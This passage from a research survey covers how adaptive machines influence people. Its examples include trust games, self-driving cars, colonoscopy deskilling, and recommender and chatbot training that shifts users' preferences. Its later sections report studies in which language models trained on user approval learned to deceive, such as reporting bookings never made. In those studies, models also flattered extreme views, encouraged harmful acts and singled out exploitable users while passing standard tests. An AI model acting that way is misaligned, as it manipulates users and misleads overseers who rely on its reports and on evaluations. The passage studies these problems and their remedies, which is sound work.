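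The third was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a participant received 20 units and chose how much to invest with the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version, which 209 people faced, aimed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot at first, sharply reduced its repayments once people trusted it, and kept everything in the last round. If someone invested very little early, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a trustee that chose its repayments at random.

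A second version, tested on 155 people, aimed to equalise the two players' total earnings, and the gap was smaller than with the other two trustees. It also began by building trust, because it could not equalise earnings if people invested too little. The same method can therefore serve or exploit people, depending on the goal. But the exploitative version relied on the game ending after ten rounds. The experiment doesn't show how long people would have kept investing after the repayments fell, or whether they would have trusted the same partner again in a new game.

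### When people refuse to respond optimally

The Stackelberg value assumes that the other side best-responds to whatever policy it faces. People in repeated dilemmas often refuse to best-respond if they think the policy is unfair. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner. An extortionate strategy takes an excessive share of what the two players gain from cooperating.

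In the experiments with language models, mutual cooperation earned 3 points each, mutual defection earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5 while the cooperator got 0. Suppose an extortioner plays a person for these payoffs, using a rule that earns it three points above 1 for every point above 1 that the person earns. If the person always cooperates, they earn about 1.9 per round and the extortioner earns 3.7. If the person cooperates less and earns only 1.5, the extortioner's income falls to 2.5. The extortioner does better than it would under mutual cooperation only if the person cooperates enough to earn at least 1.67.

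Hilbe and colleagues found that people resisted extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, which reduced their own income and the extortioner's even more. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents, but less than the generous players earned with theirs. A machine that assumed that people would best-respond would have overestimated what extortion earns.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. After learning for a while, people cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that people's response to an unfair policy can change with experience and with what they believe about their opponent. A short trial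 could therefore lead a designer to reject a policy that would have exploited people successfully in the long run.

People do not always give in to punishment either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played 49 rounds with each other, and some groups were offered a €10 bonus for being more competitive. The players who behaved like extortioners outcompeted their partners, who often defected in protest although full cooperation would have earned them more. The extortioners still reciprocated cooperation no more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and less often in one of the two bonus conditions. This was profitable with the bonus, but without it they would have earned less than the generous players in groups where no bonus was offered.

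An adaptive machine can also try to reach an agreement with people. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) presents a learning algorithm that cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other when both sides could exchange short messages. Without messages, the algorithm and its human partners often failed to cooperate. Most of the theory in earlier sections leaves out communication, so it may make cooperation with a new partner look harder than it needs to be.

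People can learn to exploit a predictable opponent in a purely competitive game. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) reports two experiments in which people played rock, paper, scissors against computer opponents, some with an exploitable pattern and some without. People learned to exploit the pattern even when this meant abandoning a choice that had just won or repeating one that had just lost. Against opponents without a pattern, they played almost at random, which left the opponent little to exploit.

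### Robots that people learn to ignore

Drivers who keep meeting the same automated car have a similar opportunity. Sagheb and colleagues tested a car that tried to make people slow down or yield, using a method that ignored how people's reactions change over time. Forty-five people chose their reactions online, and another 10 drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 12 times in each of three settings: a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

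The car influenced people at first, but by the last encounter the online participants passed it significantly more often, and the drivers in the simulator made significantly more progress along the road. Better driving skill probably doesn't explain the simulator result, because those drivers had practised alone until they consistently reached expert scores. At the roundabout, the online participants rarely yielded even at the start, so the car's influence could not decline much.

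The other two experiments tested robots that account for people's adaptation. In the first, 11 people repeatedly walked across a room while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two control methods. With one method, the drone always gave way at the same distance. With the other, it switched at random between a larger and a smaller distance, so that people could not be sure what it would do. The drone spent significantly less time reversing to avoid people when it was unpredictable. People also seemed to push past the predictable drone more towards the end, but with so few participants this trend was not statistically significant.

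In the driving experiment, 20 people each completed 180 encounters, 60 with each of three cars. The first car used the same method as before, the second added random noise to its movements, and the third planned ahead using a model of how drivers change their reactions. All three influenced drivers initially, but only the third still did after 30 encounters in the same setting. Participants rated the third car the hardest to predict and said they had to change their own behaviour more with it than with the others.

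Unpredictability also makes people trust a robot less. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, asked 30 people to drive alongside a car that tried to merge in front of them. Each person went through 20 merges with each of three controllers. One behaved transparently and tended to yield, and another was deliberately unpredictable. The third switched between these two modes, becoming unpredictable when fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded or when it inferred that the driver expected it to yield.

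Drivers increasingly took advantage of the transparent car and made more and more progress at its expense. The switching car held them back significantly better, and about as well as the unpredictable one. The median ratings on a seven-point scale were:

| | Transparent | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Comfort** | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Mun and colleagues emphasise that the switching car preserved more trust than the unpredictable one. The difference is significant, but the switching car still preserved much less trust than the transparent one. People also found the switching car harder to anticipate than the transparent one, with a median of 4 compared with 6.

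It is less clear that a car has to be unpredictable to keep its influence, since it could instead show openly that it will not yield. Mun and colleagues simulated such a car and found that the simulated driver took advantage of it just as much as of the yielding one. They concluded that predictability is what matters. But this result largely follows from how they programmed the driver, which became cautious when uncertain about the car and aggressive after a period of certainty. They did not test the assertive, transparent car with people, who might well give way to it.

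These experiments show that a driver's response to the same manoeuvre can change within a dozen encounters, which a model with a memory of only one encounter would miss. The experiments provide little information about whether such changes wear off. Each participant in the later experiments met several controllers, and the researchers varied the order so that the effects of earlier controllers would roughly cancel out. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether a driver who has learned to take advantage of one car would try the same with the next.

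Some recent robotics research still relies on people who don't adapt. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers a person into situations where their next action will reveal what they want. When helping to cook, for example, the robot begins with steps that many recipes share, so the person has to take the first distinctive one. In simulations with 30 recipes, the robot and the simulated person took an average of 0.7 unnecessary steps, compared with 7 to 11 for other methods.

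The same approach helped a robot find an opponent in hide-and-seek. In a real room, the search took 27 time steps on average, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer. But one of the researchers controlled the opponent and followed a predetermined plan. The method assumes that people keep the same goal throughout, and that a hider who has dodged the robot goes back to the original route. A person who had played several times might notice the steering and stop going back. Ghose and colleagues therefore show that steering can make goals easier to infer, but not that it keeps working with people who learn.

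### Slower changes in everyday use

An hour-long experiment cannot show whether a skill fades over months or whether it later returns. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied longer use at four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The doctors then used the AI for some examinations but not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

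Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of 6 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). One explanation is that doctors who get used to a system that marks suspicious areas look less carefully when it is switched off. These doctors were experienced, so if the explanation is correct, even a well-established skill can weaken within a few months.

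Other explanations are possible, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have missed more because they had more work. The patients or the working conditions may also have changed, because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced, even though such systems usually increase detection.

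A person may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. This group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the group without AI averaged 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Those who asked it for explanations did better on the quiz than those who left the coding to it.

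Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, but it covered only one session. The result fits the model of options that improve with use. The experiment didn't test whether the programmers would have caught up after a few weeks, or whether they would have needed the skill at all.

Long experiments on online platforms, like those at Google and Facebook, can detect such slow changes. To test for recovery, researchers would also need to have some people stop using the system and follow them long enough to see whether their old skills and habits return. The colonoscopy study cannot show whether this happens, because the doctors kept using AI for many of their patients throughout the second period.

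## When the best policy changes what people want

Policy regret gives an agent credit for the responses it brings about. If the agent's reward is a person's approval, the agent can therefore do better by changing what the person approves of. The optimality results in earlier sections count this as success because they take the rewards as given.

Suppose a recommender system shows a user two videos in a row, and its reward is the sum of the user's ratings. The user rates documentaries 6 and gossip videos 3, but watching one gossip video permanently changes those ratings to 1 for documentaries and 10 for gossip. Two documentaries earn 6 + 6 = 12, two gossip videos earn 3 + 10 = 13, and one of each earns at most 9. The best policy therefore uses the first video to change the user's taste. Over 100 videos, showing only documentaries earns 600 and showing only gossip earns 993.

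External regret is zero whether the system shows only documentaries or only gossip, but the policy regret of showing only documentaries is 1 over two videos and 393 over 100 videos. Policy regret thus penalizes a system that gave the user what they wanted.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes such problems with an extended MDP, which adds a cognitive state θ to the ordinary state s. The cognitive state includes everything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a) is the rating the person would give action a in state s under θ, and an action can change both s and θ. The model does not specify which θ to use when evaluating each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach. The video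 example is ambiguous because, judged by the person's original taste, the best policy is to show documentaries throughout, but judged by the changed taste, it is to show gossip throughout.

Treating θ as part of the environment's state, as earlier sections did with a partner's strategy, makes planning easier, but it doesn't determine whose ratings the plan should maximise.

### Whose ratings should count

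The table shows how the two policies score in the video example, assuming that the user's taste would not have changed without the system:

| Ratings used | Two documentaries | Two gossip videos |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial taste** | 12 | 6 |
| **Current taste at each step** | 12 | 13 |
| **Final taste** | 12 | 20 |
| **Taste without the system** | 12 | 6 |

Maximising current ratings means maximising the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ), where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The objective leads to a sensible result for Derek, a character that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. He would give low ratings at every step he spent as a poet, so the system doesn't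 push him to become one.

Maximizing the sum of a person's ratings at each step fails for Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates exposure −100 and being left alone 10. Exposure turns him into a believer, who rates further exposure 100 and being left alone −100. Over three steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. The system therefore converts him, although he is strongly opposed at first.

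Carroll and colleagues argue that lowering Bob's initial rating, say to −1,000, to reflect how much he minded would not solve the problem, because the believer could then raise his own ratings in response, and so on without end. Adding up ratings from different versions of a person assumes that they all use the same scale, which the usual methods of learning rewards do not ensure.

Maximizing the sum of initial ratings, R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ), protects Bob if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one, and if he changed his mind, it would try to change it back. Asking him again later may not help, because a believer will say that he wants to remain one. The objective also fails for Derek, who initially wants to become a poet. The system encourages him to become one and keeps him a poet, even though he then rates each step −10.

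Final ratings, the sum of R_θ_T(sₜ, aₜ), reflect the idea that people judge best in hindsight. They work well for clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Those users rate the whole experience poorly, so the system avoids clickbait. With Bob, however, final ratings justify manipulation even if there is only one step, because he rates his conversion 100 once he has become a believer. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's finished answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, so a model can improve its results by persuading the person who judges it.

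A fourth objective uses the ratings the person would have had without the system:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no system) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ).

This protects Bob and still allows for tastes that mature on their own. It fails for Derek if he would have kept his ambition without the system, because the system then pursues that ambition even as he comes to hate the result.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates a related idea with a robot whose short route is blocked by a person. The robot is trained as if the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. It therefore gains nothing by pushing the person into a river, and takes the long way round. This removes the incentive to influence people, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can still influence them as a side effect.

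The remaining option is to limit influence directly. The system maximises current ratings, but only among policies under which the person's cognitive state develops just as it would have without the system. This gives acceptable answers for Bob, Derek and the clickbait example. But it also rules out any tutor or therapist whose purpose is to change how someone thinks. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it permits is doing nothing.

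They propose a looser limit, under which a policy is acceptable if every possible version of the person prefers it to the system doing nothing. The system then picks an acceptable policy such that no other acceptable policy is better for one version without being worse for another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which is best, but all three think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, the system must still do nothing, because his present self objects to any exposure.

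### A recommender that moved its users' tastes

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had tested some of these objectives on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all of them started near the same point. In two regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over a session of ten choices. Penalised versions also earned reward for items that users would have liked with their initial tastes and with their natural tastes, each weighted equally with engagement. (Natural tastes were those that users developed with a recommender that chose at random.)

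| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Next item** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Whole session** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| **Next item, penalised** | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| **Whole session, penalised** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning for the whole session raised engagement by 31%, mostly by driving users into one small region of the circle. What they then consumed had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalised version lost 30% of that engagement but scored far better on the other two measures.

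A real company can't observe its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what users had been shown and had chosen. Recommenders trained on this network's simulated users behaved much like those trained on the original simulated users, and the penalised version again did better overall. But the method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and the researchers deliberately built an environment that rewarded shifting tastes. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm will shift tastes when this is rewarded, but not how often real platforms reward it.

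### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with language models. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each iteration, it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. Training then made highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely, as a company could do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. There were four settings:

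- In therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use.
- In booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this.
- Users asking for advice were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asking political questions revealed their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. The model encouraged drug use and violence, reported bookings it had never made, and agreed with extreme political views. The advice setting comes closest to the video example. Users who took the harmful step had a good experience and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the risks and nudge users towards that step. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

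In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with users), so a company that relied on average scores would have missed the problem.

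The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

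All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Real users may be harder to exploit. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also trained models on simulated audiences, notes that people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims. The conversations were also very short, with only one or two replies from the model. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. The experiments therefore don't show whether models would learn to change people slowly over many conversations, although Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves.

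### Approval from real users

Companies already optimise chatbots for real users' engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The developers also selected training examples using the predicted chance that a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Of the eight versions released after the public launch, seven increased engagement, with engagement depth rising by up to 19.4%.

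The eighth version was over-optimised. Its replies beat the previous version's in 70.7% of cases when scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Each comparison lasted seven days and measured engagement, so the results don't show whether the characters changed what users wanted or whether users were better off.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than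 average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes selected the riskier reply.

These are correlations, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to an assistant. The ratings still suggest that training on immediate approval would sometimes make a model's behavior worse.

Asking users later would correct only some of these ratings. In about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many soon regretted it, so their later ratings would have been lower. In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or similar distortions that Claude had confirmed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still held these beliefs at the end of the conversation, so, like Bob, they might have kept giving high ratings.

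*RLHS* (2025) proposes delaying feedback during training until evaluators have seen a simulated outcome of the advice, so a chatbot gains less by making a bad purchase sound good. This should help with false promises like those in the booking setting, because the outcome exposes them. It helps less if the advice has also changed the person's standards for judging the outcome.

### Helping people also changes them

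Teachers, doctors and friends change what people want too, often for the better. A ban on all influence would rule out much of what makes an assistant useful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should govern it instead of aiming for neutrality.

Carroll and colleagues show why no formula can do this using ratings alone. Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates the nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges 100 and their absence −100. These ratings are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects on θ, so any objective that depends only on the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise.

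Many people would want the system to treat the two differently because of how the change comes about and what it leads to. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if it is legitimate, for example because the person has thought the matter through. The system may ignore changes that come from failing to consider all the information. To apply this distinction, a developer has to know what caused the change, and can't learn that from two sets of ratings taken at different times.

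Sharma and colleagues use criteria that do not depend on approval. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less consistent with their values. By this definition, good teaching does not disempower a student even if it changes their interests, and losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. The criteria are difficult to apply because a conversation rarely shows what a person's values are or what they do next, so the researchers could usually assess only the potential for harm.

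People help each other in ways that most of them find acceptable, even without a general theory. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason for cautious optimism about AI systems. They think developers will have to either build systems that rarely influence anyone or judge explicitly which influence is acceptable.

### Short horizons as a safeguard

In the opening example, a system that considers only the next video will show a documentary, since 6 is more than 3. It has no reason to change the viewer's taste, because the gain comes later. Similarly, converting Bob is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least three steps.

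Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for environments without randomness in which one action permanently changes the person's ratings. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than the best average without it, then for any long enough horizon, every policy that maximises current ratings makes the change. This holds however much the person dislikes the change at first, because the initial loss in ratings is finite and the later gain keeps accumulating.

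Shortening the horizon also removes the incentive to help in ways that take time, as with exercise in the last example of options that improve with use. A tutor that maximised a student's satisfaction with the next answer would have little reason to set difficult problems. In the simulated recommender, the penalised version that planned for the whole session did better, judged by users' initial and natural tastes, than the one that considered only the next item. A longer horizon helped there once the objective included something other than engagement.

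A short horizon also does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait attracts users at once but loses their trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. In Williams and colleagues' therapy and political settings, the model learned to manipulate and flatter even though it gave only one reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed, which a model can do in a single reply even if the user revealed the belief over many earlier messages. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for users' well-being and describes short-term signals as part of the problem, because they reward validation now even if it harms the user later.

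There may also be no safe intermediate horizon. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing the person gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then a reward that starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step. Doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence the person.

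A system's horizon can be hard to identify. Suppose a recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted effect on how long users stay with the service. Each choice looks short-sighted, but the prediction covers users' future behavior. Repeatedly retraining the predictor on the results works like reinforcement learning and can produce the same long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest judging such a system by the longest period its metrics cover.

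*MONA* (2025) tries to keep some long-term benefits without training on long-term results. The agent maximises only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement in advance, so later rewards never reinforce earlier steps. An agent trained this way can't learn by trial and error that showing a gossip video now leads to higher ratings later. It can still set a difficult exercise if the overseer expects this to help, but it will miss any long-term benefit that the overseer doesn't foresee. The overseer must also decide whether a change in the user's taste would be a benefit.
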